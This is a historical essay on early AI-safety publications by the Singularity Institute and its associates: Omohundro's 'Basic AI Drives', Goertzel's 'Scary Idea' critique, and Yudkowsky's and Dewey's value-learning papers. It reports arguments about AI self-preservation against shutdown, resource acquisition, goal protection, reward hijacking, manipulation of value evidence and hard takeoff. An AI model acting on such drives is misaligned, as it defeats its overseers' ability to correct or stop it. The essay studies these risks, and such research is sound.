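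In return he got Springer's name and room for a 113-page chapter, longer than any ordinary journal would have printed. The editors' own chapter on their AI system, Novamente, has fewer than 70 pages. The book also belonged to a series whose advisory board included Stuart Russell and Tom Mitchell, two of the best-known people in AI. This was a prestigious association for an author without a degree, but members of such a board lend their names to a whole series and may never see a particular book.

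### Goertzel's ties to the Institute

In their preface, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that they had gathered the papers "from our colleagues", but they did not mention outside referees. They deliberately included people who disagreed with them, and established researchers such as Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter contributed. Yudkowsky's inclusion is therefore evidence that two people in his field found his ideas interesting, but only weak evidence that anyone had checked them.

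Goertzel chose the chapter more than five years before he took a position at the Institute, so he was not doing his employer a favour. But he already admired Yudkowsky's work, and he and the Institute became much closer soon after the book appeared. Timelines Wiki dates his appointment as Director of Research to September 2007. In 2008 the Institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente LLC, provided the first money for OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI from some of Novamente's code. Google's Summer of Code paid for eleven interns to work on it that summer.

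Goertzel had less control over the Institute's research than his title, Director of Research, suggests. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) recalled that he had never directed any of its research except OpenCog. He linked the title to the period when the Institute was funding OpenCog, which fits 2008 better than September 2007. His relationship with the Institute weakened after Michael Vassar took over from Tyler Emerson in 2009. Once the Institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, Goertzel gave up the title but remained an adviser.

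OpenCog was an odd project for the Institute to help pay for. Four years earlier, the Institute had promised not to start on an AGI without a proof of safety, and OpenCog had no such proof. Supporting it gave the Institute a link to people who were writing software, but also made the Institute's warnings look less firm.

### Omohundro and the chess robot

Goertzel, then the Institute's Director of Research, edited the proceedings of the first AGI conference, held in 2008, with Pei Wang and Stan Franklin. MIRI's publication list includes no papers at an AGI conference until 2011, after Goertzel had given up the post. If the Institute had been submitting papers when he edited the volume, he would have had a serious conflict of interest.

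The 2008 paper that mattered most to the Institute was "The Basic AI Drives", by Steve Omohundro, who had spoken at its 2007 Summit but was not on its staff. He gave his affiliation as Self-Aware Systems, his own company in Palo Alto.

Omohundro argued that intelligent machines with very different goals would behave in some of the same ways. His example was a robot built only to play chess. It would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then win no more games, and to acquire more computers, because they would help it play better. It would also protect its utility function, the rule it uses to score how desirable each outcome is, because with a different rule it might stop pursuing its present goal. Yudkowsky had given the same reason in 2001.

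In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had argued that an AI would not develop a human instinct for self-preservation by accident. Omohundro's robot also lacks that instinct, but it protects itself because doing so helps it win at chess. Leaving out human selfishness therefore does not make a machine safe. The argument assumes a machine that can plan far ahead and pursues its goal without limit, unlike a simple chess program. Carl Shulman took up the subject in a 2010 working paper for the Institute. By then the Institute could cite a conference paper in which an outside author had reached one of its main conclusions.

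### The "Scary Idea"

By October 2010 Goertzel was arguing with the Institute's supporters in public. When he wrote a blog post about OpenCog, they commented that they hoped the project would fail before it killed everybody. One compared building an AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust.

Goertzel replied with a long post about what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he complained that nobody had set out a clear argument that it probably would. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and he offered to revise the post if someone sent him a link to one.

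Since he could not find the argument, he put it together himself from what he had read and heard:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for the real ones.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it will probably improve itself very quickly, in a "hard takeoff" that people have little hope of stopping.
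4. A hard takeoff will probably end in disaster unless the AGI had a provably Friendly design from the start.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from these premises, and he found the first one reasonably plausible. He doubted the second because he thought human values were probably robust, given how much they have changed over time and how many forms they already take. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but unlikely until a machine had clearly reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no firm opinion on how a takeoff would end if the AGI seemed friendly but nobody had proved that it was.

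He also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. A proof about an ideal computer might not hold for a real one, because people may have misunderstood the laws of physics that real computers obey. Nor could anyone yet define "Friendliness" precisely enough to prove that a machine had it. He did not think CEV solved this problem, calling it "a great SF notion" but impossible to carry out. His own design, GOLEM, might allow a proof but needed far too much computing power to build. He wanted researchers to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study how they behaved, and use the results to decide what to do next.

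His criticism of the Institute's writing was fair. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* had been in print for two years, yet a sympathetic expert who had read it still had to assemble the case himself, which most academics would never manage. His objections to the argument are less convincing. Human values may have survived so many changes because every generation has had much the same kind of brain, which an AI would not have. His plan to learn from early AGIs is also safe only if none of them can start a hard takeoff, and he recognised that this was the real disagreement. He also moved quickly from saying that disaster was unproven to concluding that work should go ahead, although even a modest chance of human extinction would make most people hesitate.

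Part of the Institute's own audience shared his complaint. The LessWrong discussion *Ben Goertzel* (2010) links to a post from three days later titled "What I would like the SIAI to publish". Other readers questioned Goertzel's claim that Nick Bostrom rejected the Scary Idea, and asked for a source. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) supported their doubts, with a chapter on why disaster might be the default outcome.

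The Institute answered mainly by writing more. MIRI's list for 2010 includes "Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence", a working paper by Yudkowsky and six colleagues, but does not show whether it came out before or after Goertzel's post. The Institute's new director, Muehlhauser, then took up the dispute with Goertzel directly. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) began with points on which the two agreed, including that humanity was on a risky course. One reader could not see why Goertzel was not alarmed by his own project when he seemed to accept that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value.

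### Why simple goals fail

The fourth AGI conference, AGI-11, took place in Mountain View, California, in August 2011. Yudkowsky's paper there dealt with the second premise on Goertzel's list, the fragility of human values. He had already presented it at the Winter Intelligence Conference.

In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) addressed two common reactions to the problem of making a superintelligent AI turn out well. Some people immediately propose a simple design they think will work, and others say that nobody should "constrain" an AI. Yudkowsky thought both groups imagined something inside the machine that would understand what they meant.

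Yudkowsky illustrated the mistake with a story from a website about computer blunders. A student wrote a program that printed a total before calculating it, so the answer was always zero. When someone explained the error, the student replied that the right order was logical and the computer ought to rearrange the instructions. Yudkowsky argued that an AI will not repair its own goals, just as that computer would not repair the student's program. He also argued that a programmer who leaves the goals alone does not free a better self underneath, because the machine contains only what its makers and its experience have put there.

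Yudkowsky's standard example of a simple design was a proposal Bill Hibbard published in 2001. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to value it. Yudkowsky had attacked this on his blog in *Magical Categories*, repeating his warning about tiny smiling faces from CEV. Hibbard objected that any superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a happy person. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the machine might still count both as smiles, because its training had never shown it which one people cared about.

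A longer list of goals helps less than it seems to. Yudkowsky cited the philosopher William Frankena's list of many things that people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. According to the LessWrong entry *Complexity of value*, the items do not seem to reduce to one another, and many have no simple definition that a programmer could write down. Leaving out just one could ruin the result. For example, an AI that understood every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever.

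If Omohundro was right, such a mistake would be hard to undo, because the AI would defend its existing goals. Yudkowsky concluded that designers should have an AI learn and inherit human values in detail before it refines them through reflection. He showed convincingly that several simple proposals fail. His case that an AI needs a nearly complete set of human values was weaker, since an AI that only answered questions or carried out small tasks might need much less.

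The conference paper is six pages long, and Yudkowsky described it in the abstract as a "much-shortened" form of a paper on the Institute's website. MIRI's list gives the title of the longer version, "Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", but records it as part of the proceedings. So a scholar who wanted the whole argument had to read a self-published document. Supporters already knew the argument, and in the LessWrong discussion *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, one reader called it "mostly stuff we've heard before", though useful to have in one place. A later copy of Springer's page for the conference version shows 21 citations.

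### Dewey's agent that learns what to want

The Institute's other paper at AGI-11 was more mathematical. In *Learning what to value*, Dewey (2011) began with a weakness in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program receives a numerical reward and learns to get as much of it as possible. A robot rewarded for making good tea may do so, but its goal is the reward. If it becomes clever enough to take control of the reward signal, it no longer has a reason to make tea.

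Dewey proposed an agent that does not know its own utility function. It has a set of possible ones and judges from experience which is likely to be right. In simplified notation, the agent chooses the action *a* that gives the highest value of

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

Here *h* is a complete history of everything the agent does and observes, and *U* is one of the possible utility functions. For each history, the agent multiplies the history's value under each utility function, U(h), by the probability that this function is the right one given what happened in that history, and adds up the results. It then averages these sums over all the histories that might follow from the action, weighted by their probability.

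In an invented example, a robot assigns a 60 per cent probability to its owner wanting tea and 40 per cent to her wanting coffee. The right drink scores 10 and the wrong one 0. The robot can also ask her first, but it loses 1 point for doing so because she dislikes interruptions. She is distracted, so her answer is right only 90 per cent of the time.

| Plan | Chance of the right drink | Expected score |
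|---|---|---|
| Make tea at once | 60% | 6 |
| Make coffee at once | 40% | 4 |
| Ask, then make the drink she names | 90% | 9 − 1 = 8 |

The robot asks because it expects the answer to improve its choice enough to justify the interruption. Yudkowsky wanted the same behaviour in 2001, when he proposed that an AI should treat its goals as guesses and its programmers' corrections as evidence. Dewey expressed a similar idea as a short formula in a conference paper. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a more general result in decision theory, that under broad conditions an agent unsure of its values can expect to gain by pausing to refine them.

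The weak point of Dewey's formula is P(U | h), the rule for what counts as evidence. Suppose the robot could also play a recording of its owner saying "tea", again losing 1 point. If the rule counts every "tea" the robot hears as her answer, playing the recording raises the robot's confidence in tea from 60 to about 93 per cent. Its expected score is then 9.3 − 1 = 8.3, which is higher than if it asked her. If the rule counts the recording as no new information, the robot's confidence stays at 60 per cent and its expected score is only 5. The formula therefore prevents this cheating only if somebody supplies a good rule, and Dewey left open how to find one for human values.

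Later researchers worked on this gap. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied agents whose present values give them a reason to manipulate what they learn next. He found that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probabilities over utility functions, as Dewey's does, but thought this type might be too restrictive. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that treats its reward as evidence about the true utility function instead of as the thing to maximise.

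Hibbard also noticed the paper within months, and in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) he summarised Dewey's warning that agents may satisfy the goals people wrote for them while defeating the purpose of those goals. The AGI conference had helped to turn Hibbard from one of the Institute's targets into a contributor. He presented two papers on safe AI at the next one, and both are on MIRI's list of publications.

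### How the wider field saw the conference

According to the publisher's description of the AGI-11 proceedings, the organisers received 103 submissions and accepted 28 full papers and 26 short ones. The acceptance rate was therefore 52 per cent, or 27 per cent if only full papers count, so selection was real but fairly lenient. Yudkowsky's and Dewey's papers, at six pages each, were probably among the short ones. The description also calls the papers "carefully reviewed", a standard phrase for such volumes, but does not give the number of referees for each paper or say whether they knew the authors' names.

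By then Goertzel no longer worked for the Institute or edited the proceedings, so acceptance was more independent than it would have been in 2008. But the researchers involved were still a small group. Of the three editors, Schmidhuber had written two chapters for Goertzel's book, and Moshe Looks of Google had worked with Goertzel on Novamente.

There is little direct evidence of what mainstream AI researchers thought of the conference. Goertzel and Pennachin had written in 2007 that AGI work kept "a very low profile" among scientists, and that research on narrow tasks such as chess and medical diagnosis dominated the field. They had also seen a few workshops on "human-level intelligence" at academic conferences, which they took as a sign of growing interest.

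The clearest recognition came from the standard university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the first chapter of the third edition, published in December 2009, they briefly described AGI as a subfield, mentioned its first conference and cited Goertzel and Pennachin's book. They also named Friendly AI as a concern, citing Omohundro's paper and one of Yudkowsky's chapters for Oxford University Press, though not "Levels of Organization". Students across the world could now come across the Institute's subject when they began studying AI.

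## Two chapters in Oxford's Global Catastrophic Risks

In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of chapters on dangers that could kill much or all of humanity. Its editors were Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade. Yudkowsky wrote two of the chapters, one explaining why people misjudge such dangers and the other arguing that advanced AI is one of them.

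Most of the other authors had credentials that Yudkowsky lacked. Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society, wrote the foreword. The contributors included the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek, the American federal judge Richard Posner and the climate scientist Myles Allen. But the book also included outsiders such as Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who ran a small advocacy group and wrote about nanotechnology.

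### How the chapters came about

Bostrom knew the Institute's circle well. He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, whose conferences the Institute sponsored. He also had few other people to ask for a chapter on AI. In a draft of that chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that there were "no existing major works to cite (as of January 2006)" on the global risks of AI.

Timelines Wiki dates both chapters to 2005, but that remark suggests Yudkowsky was still working on the second one the following winter. On 4 June 2006 he sent links to both drafts to eight mailing lists (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*). He warned that he might not have much time for more editing, though he could still correct "gross mistakes". He also asked people to redirect any links to *Creating Friendly AI* to the new chapter, which he called the standard introduction to the subject. He had disowned the older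 paper, so the new chapter gave other scholars a statement of his current views to cite.

### What the editors and the press checked

In a footnote to the AI chapter, Yudkowsky thanks thirteen people for comments, including both editors. At least three of the others worked on AI: Ben Goertzel, Eric Baum and Bill Hibbard. Neither the footnote nor his messages from that June mention an anonymous referee.

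According to Yudkowsky, the editors asked him to quote named people who held the views he was attacking. A good referee might have asked for the same, because it stops an author from inventing weak opponents. Yudkowsky found this hard because he had met most of these views in conversation or in emails written in half an hour.

The chapter on biases was edited between draft and print, but its argument did not change. In the August 2006 draft, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that humanity had never yet encountered an extinction event. The printed version, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), adds a footnote in which Ćirković points out that a volcanic eruption about 75,000 years ago may have come close. Another new footnote explains that a figure for the survival of start-ups covers all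 new businesses, including small restaurants. Editing also introduced mistakes. The draft's "analog brain" became an "analogous brain", and "cognitive busyness", meaning that a person has too much to think about, became "cognitive business".

### Why people misjudge an AI

"Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" begins by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Yudkowsky traced this to the way people predict one another. They imagine themselves in the other person's place, which works because all human brains have much the same design.

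He used genetics to explain why. If an organ needs ten genes, and each is present independently in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 (2¹⁰) will have all ten. The complete organ is then too rare for natural selection to favour it, so complex organs can evolve only from genes that nearly everyone already has. People therefore share the same complex machinery, including that of emotion, though they differ in details.

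The same habit misleads people when the other mind is not human. Old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked whether an insect would find her attractive. If asked, he might reply that advanced aliens would notice how nice soft skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want such a change. Yudkowsky called this a "fallacy-at-one-remove", because the artist starts from his conclusion and looks for neutral-sounding reasons to support it. People make the same mistake about AI when they say that a sufficiently clever machine would see for itself that it ought to be kind.

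He also cited a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in several places at once, yet when they retold stories about him, they described him as doing one thing at a time in one place. Another group heard the same stories about "Uncomp", a computer with sensors covering the whole earth, and made the same error less strongly. This is decent evidence that people can hold a belief about a strange mind and then forget to use it. It is weaker evidence about specialists, who have longer to think than somebody retelling a story.

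### The range of possible minds

Yudkowsky then asked his readers to picture a map of every possible mind. All humans fit into one tiny circle, and all life on earth into a slightly larger one. Nothing in the rest of the map is familiar, and two AIs from different parts of it might have less in common than a person and a petunia. So nobody can say what "an AI" would do, any more than what "a program" does.

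Engineers can make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand, even though mathematicians have proved that no general method can tell what an arbitrary program will do, or even whether it multiplies two numbers. Similarly, an engineer can promise that a bridge will carry thirty tons without knowing the strength of every possible structure. Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to work to the same standard. He feared that they would combine methods that happened to work, without knowing why, and then assume that the resulting AI would be benevolent.

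Yudkowsky's fear has held up better than his view of the technology. Companies now do train large neural networks without knowing in detail how they work. But he had also compared early hopes for neural networks to alchemy, and today's most capable AI systems are descended from those early networks.

The chapter next argues that people underestimate what intelligence can do. The word makes them think of the difference between Einstein and an ordinary person, which is tiny on a scale that starts with the amoeba. People who say that intelligence is no match for a gun forget that guns are a product of intelligence.

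However, knowing that a machine is highly capable is not enough to predict its goals. An AI that could bake cheesecakes the size of cities will not necessarily bake any. It may harm people simply because they are in its way. Yudkowsky made this point in what became his best-known sentence: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

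### Two ways to fail

Yudkowsky divided the failures he expected into philosophical and technical ones, though he admitted that the two overlap. In a philosophical failure, the builders choose the wrong goal and the AI carries it out faithfully. His example was the many decent people of the late nineteenth century who expected communism to make everyone happier. If they had been able to program an AI to bring about communism, it would have done so whether or not that made anyone happier.

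In a technical failure, the program does not do what its builders think it does. Yudkowsky told a story about researchers who trained a neural network for the US Army to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network passed a test on photographs they had not used in training, then failed when the army tried it. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Teachers of AI like to tell this story, but nobody has found a reliable account of the experiment, and it may be a legend. Researchers have since recorded many real cases of the same problem.

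His main example of a technical failure was Hibbard's 2001 proposal to "hard-wire" a learned ability to recognise human happiness into a more intelligent machine as its goal. Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique, quotes the passage in which he answers yes. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it "appears to work fine during development". Once it could manufacture its own smiles, it would no longer need to please people.

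### How fast an AI might improve

Builders could correct such mistakes if they noticed them in time, so much depends on how fast an AI improves. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had pointed out that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still, and so on. Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. They stacked uranium and graphite by hand in layers, and the reaction kept dying out until each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly more than one other atom to split (1.0006 in the reactor's first run). The reaction then grew by itself.

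Even such a small excess makes a large difference. If each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process stops after a total of about 1,667, or 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994). If the average is 1.0006, the number of improvements in each round keeps growing, doubling about every 1,155 rounds. A computer might get through those rounds quickly. Yudkowsky concluded that slow progress in AI research can't be used to predict how fast an AI would change once it could do the research itself.

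The comparison shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not that it is likely. Neutrons do not get harder to produce as a reaction continues, but a program's easiest improvements may come first, in which case the average would fall back below one. Robin Hanson, an economist who had commented on the draft and also contributed to the Oxford book, argued with Yudkowsky about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought a large jump was probable. He also thought it was safer to assume one, because a plan that depends on a gradual rise fails completely if the rise is sudden.

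### Hibbard's objection

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin, answered with three complaints the day after Yudkowsky posted the drafts. He said he had never suggested using a neural network like the one in the tank story. He argued that a superintelligent machine would recognise human happiness better than people do, so smiley faces would not fool it. He also said he had already replaced the proposal, in a 2004 paper, with one in which the machine never stops learning what happiness is.

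Hibbard (2006) was sharper in *Reply to AIRisk*, a note for the public. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. He thought this showed a "preference for drama over reason".

Yudkowsky explained that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had picked Hibbard because the editors wanted names and Hibbard had published the idea in a peer-reviewed journal. Yudkowsky had found the idea in Hibbard's book and then searched his articles for a version he could quote. Publishing in the proper way thus exposed Hibbard to an attack that people who had said the same thing in an email escaped. The journal was *Computer Graphics*, which Yudkowsky mistakenly called an AI journal.

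Yudkowsky answered the charge of contradiction in a second message, on 12 June, with the distinction he later repeated on his blog, between telling two kinds of face apart and counting only one of them as a success. In simplified form, his example looks like this:

| Rule the AI might learn | Smiling person | Dog | Tiny smiley face |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A happy human being" | Yes | No | No |
| "A smile-shaped pattern" | Yes | No | Yes |

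The training pictures show only people and dogs, for which both rules give the same answers. The AI encounters a tiny smiley face only after it has become powerful enough to make one. More intelligence does not help it choose the rule its builders had in mind, because the pictures contain no information about which rule that was.

Hibbard replied that people agree almost unanimously about what a human being is, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. Yudkowsky had already objected to this version in his message of 12 June, arguing that a machine rewarded for hearing people agree might fill space with tiny loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!"

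Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, since a machine can know exactly what people mean and still pursue something else. But the chapter needed to answer Hibbard's question of whether reinforcement learning must always go wrong or does so only in badly chosen examples. Yudkowsky believed the problem was general, and his example shows how it could arise, but he did not prove that every reinforcement learning system would have it. Hibbard's confidence that machines could learn human categories also looks more reasonable now than it did then, because language models have learned many of them from human writing.

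Hibbard had a fair grievance about the quotation too. He no longer defended the hard-wired version and asked Yudkowsky to quote the 2004 paper instead. Yudkowsky refused, saying that no paragraph in it was as easy for an outsider to follow. He promised a footnote linking to Hibbard's reply and mentioning the newer proposal. Posting the draft to mailing lists probably checked this passage better than anonymous review would have, because an ordinary referee would have had no reason to know about any of this. The two sides later worked together. MIRI's list includes a 2014 article that Hibbard wrote with Luke Muehlhauser for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American society for computing.

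### Birds in an oil pond

Yudkowsky advised people to read the chapter on biases first. It was also the easier one to write, he explained, because AI was not yet a settled subject, whereas for biases "one need simply quote the literature". The chapter surveys psychological experiments on how people misjudge probabilities and risks.

One of these, by Desvousges and colleagues in 1993, concerned birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds. The researchers asked people how large a tax increase they would accept to pay for nets over the ponds. They told each of three groups a different number of birds, and Yudkowsky gives the average answers. The last column shows each average divided by the number of birds.

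| Birds saved each year | Average tax increase accepted | Amount per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.044 cents |

People offered only 10 per cent more for a hundred times as many birds, a pattern psychologists call scope neglect. The usual explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and pay according to how the picture makes them feel, whatever the number of birds. Yudkowsky found the same pattern in studies of human deaths. When researchers described a risk from drinking water as 600 times greater, people offered only four times as much to remove it. He concluded that a disaster killing 100 million people does not move anyone ten times as much as one killing 10 million.

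Economists have disputed the bird survey since the 1990s, partly because courts might use such surveys to decide what an oil company owes for a spill. Critics pointed out that the survey also described even the largest number as only about 2 per cent of the bird population, which may have made all three numbers sound small. Many later surveys have found that people offer more to save more, though usually far less than in proportion. The weaker result in the water study is therefore typical, unlike the extreme one in the table. Teachers still use the example. In *Lecture 18*, Steinhardt (2022) began a university statistics class on cognitive biases by asking half the students about 2,000 gulls in danger from an oil spill and the other half about 200,000.

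Yudkowsky also wrote in the chapter that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all go right, and to underestimate the chance that at least one will go wrong. If seven independent events each have a 90 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all seven happen is only 48 per cent. If seven independent dangers each have a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 52 per cent. Any one of the dangers in the book could cause human extinction, so Yudkowsky expected people to underestimate the total risk.

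These biases explain why people might ignore a danger from AI, but they are not evidence that the danger exists. Some of them also count against Yudkowsky. He reported that vivid details make a story more convincing although each one makes it less probable, and a sceptic could say this about his galaxy of smiley faces. He saw the general problem and told readers to refute an opponent's facts before discussing the opponent's psychology. He also gave himself as an example of bias, saying that when he first thought about future technologies, he expected the greatest benefits from AI and so felt no anxiety about it.

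### Who read them

The most valuable citation came about a year and a half after the book, in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In discussing the ethics and risks of the field, they reported Yudkowsky's view, from the AI chapter, that "friendliness (a desire not to harm humans) should be designed in from the start", by designers who expect their own designs to have flaws and the machine to change as it learns. They treated this as a serious engineering problem and did not say whether they thought he had solved it.

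Oxford's name probably helped here, since a textbook author can cite an Oxford chapter without having to explain who wrote it. But it may not have been decisive. Russell and Norvig also cited Omohundro's conference paper, which appeared in a much less prestigious volume, and Norvig already knew of the Institute because he had spoken at its 2007 Summit.

Both chapters were free on the Institute's website two years before Oxford published them, and Yudkowsky later put copies on his own site. There Yudkowsky (2008) labelled the AI chapter a draft for the Oxford volume. He let anyone copy and distribute either chapter, provided they credited him and left the text unaltered. MIRI's list links to translations of the AI chapter into Chinese, Italian, Korean, Portuguese and Russian, and of the biases chapter into three of these languages. An abridged version of the AI chapter, *Friendly Artificial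 Intelligence*, later appeared in Springer's *Singularity Hypotheses*.

A blogger who called Yudkowsky a friend received a free copy of the biases chapter directly from him and wrote about it in a post on CBS News' *Heuristics and Biases*. He thought it the best discussion of the subject he had read, praised it as unusually accessible to lay readers, and told his own readers to print it out. He gave the title with the American spelling "judgment", as in the draft, and introduced Yudkowsky as an extraordinary thinker from the Singularity Institute.

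## Papers at philosophy and computing conferences, 2009 and 2010

Yudkowsky's book chapters had depended on editors who already knew his work, but anyone could send an abstract to the conferences on computing and philosophy. In 2009 and 2010, people connected with the Institute gave nine papers at these conferences: two in Barcelona, two in Tokyo and five in Munich. Yudkowsky wrote none of them. Carl Shulman wrote or co-wrote five, and several of the other authors were students.

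### How the conferences chose papers

All three meetings belonged to the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP), which runs a European conference, ECAP, and an Asia-Pacific one, AP-CAP. They covered a very wide range of subjects and attracted philosophers, computer scientists, roboticists and social scientists. Dodig Crnkovic (2009), in *European Computing and Philosophy*, reported that in Barcelona Luciano Floridi, the association's president, spoke on how information networks produce knowledge, and Kevin Warwick on putting rat neurons into robots. According to IACAP's *AP-CAP 2009*, the main speakers in Tokyo included Hiroshi Ishiguro, an engineer known for building robots that look like people.

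ECAP already accepted the Institute's subject as respectable. In both years the conference had a separate track, or series of sessions, called "Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies", run by Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex. For Munich, Eden (2010), in *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies*, invited papers on "safe and unsafe artificial general intelligence and preventative measures", which nearly described the Institute's work. The Tokyo conference had a track on transhumanism and another on the ethics of robots.

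Reviewers judged short summaries. Authors sent about 1,000 words to the Barcelona conference and heard back three weeks after the deadline, according to a call for papers that a philosophy blog mistakenly headed *ECAP 2008* (2008). The Tokyo organisers set the same limit in IACAP's *Asia-Pacific Computing and Philosophy* and promised that authors and reviewers would not know one another's names, which was useful to authors without doctorates. But the finished papers, which had to be under ten pages, were due on 15 September, and the organisers planned to put them online six days later, so nobody had much time to check them. Readers could then comment on the papers and vote for the best one.

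In his call for papers for ECAP 2009, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduced as *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies*, Eden offered authors in his track the chance of a place in a special issue of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, an established journal. MIRI lists neither of the Institute's two Barcelona papers as a journal article.

### The Visiting Fellows Program

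The Institute took summer interns in 2008 and in 2009 set up the Visiting Fellows Program, in which graduate and undergraduate students in AI-related fields worked on talks and papers. The best account of the program's results is *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a review of the Institute's tax filings by an unaffiliated LessWrong reader. It reproduces the Institute's own list of its fellows' work from 2009, which includes all four of that year's conference papers and a mathematical paper by Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow. The reviewer also found that the Institute spent less in 2009 than in 2008.

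A 1,000-word conference submission suits a student on a short visit much better than a journal article does, but the papers were slight. Each of the two Tokyo papers fills three pages of the proceedings.

One of these papers, *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), addressed researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to make artificial agents behave well. Those researchers usually imagined robots less capable than people, which engineers would improve gradually in a society that people still ran. Shulman and his co-authors accepted that this was reasonable for the near future, but pointed out that it might not hold for machines at least as capable as people, and wanted work on that harder case to begin early.

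Their other Tokyo paper, *Which consequentialism?* (2009), discussed proposals to give a machine a moral theory that judges actions by their results. Such theories differ on many points, and philosophers' intuitions about them conflict. The authors concluded that machine ethics would need help from moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgements.

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009), presented in Barcelona, considered calls for governments to slow AI research. If machines designed their own successors, change might come too fast for people to think about or supervise, and regulation could give them more time. But as with weapons, a country that holds back may lose to one that does not.

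MIRI's list names Stuart Armstrong as co-author of that paper, but the Institute's list from the time credits only Shulman. Armstrong may have joined when the two revised the work. He later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but Shulman and Armstrong (2011) listed his employer as InhibOx, a company that used computers to look for new drugs. Anders Sandberg, who gave a paper with Shulman in Munich, was therefore the only co-author from the Future of Humanity Institute at these conferences.

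### Why a late breakthrough might be a sudden one

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) began *Implications of a software-limited singularity* with an argument that several well-known writers on AI had made. These writers argued that computers more powerful than a human brain would be cheap within a few decades, and that somebody would probably write the software for human-level AI within twenty years after that. They concluded that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

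Critics usually dispute the second step, because people could have fast computers without knowing how to program a mind. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the critics were right.

The day after the talk, Sandberg (2010) explained their reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*. Faster computers had helped a good deal in chess, computer vision and text processing, but new methods often helped more. Since 1970, hardware had improved about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not risen comparably. He suspected that the missing ideas have to come one after another. If so, 10,000 researchers working for a year probably cannot replace 1,000 working for ten years.

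If hardware is the only obstacle, somebody will build a human-level AI as soon as any computer can run it. That AI will need roughly the biggest machine its makers can afford, leaving little computing power for a second copy, so the number of AIs can grow only as fast as computers improve.

If the obstacle is software, computers continue to improve for years after they are powerful enough to run an AI, while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time someone finds them, there is far more hardware than one AI needs. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang".

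In an invented example, a leading project can first afford the hardware for one human-level AI in 2040, and the computing power it can buy doubles every two years. The project can use any computing power beyond what one AI needs to run more copies or, if the program allows, to run one copy faster.

| Year the software is ready | Copies the project can run at once | Time one fast copy needs for a year's thinking |
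|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2050 | 32 | 11 days |
| 2060 | 1,024 | 8.6 hours |
| 2070 | 32,768 | 16 minutes |

The project can run 1,024 copies on the first day if the breakthrough comes in 2060, but must wait twenty years to do so if it comes in 2040, unless the AI finds a way to speed things up.

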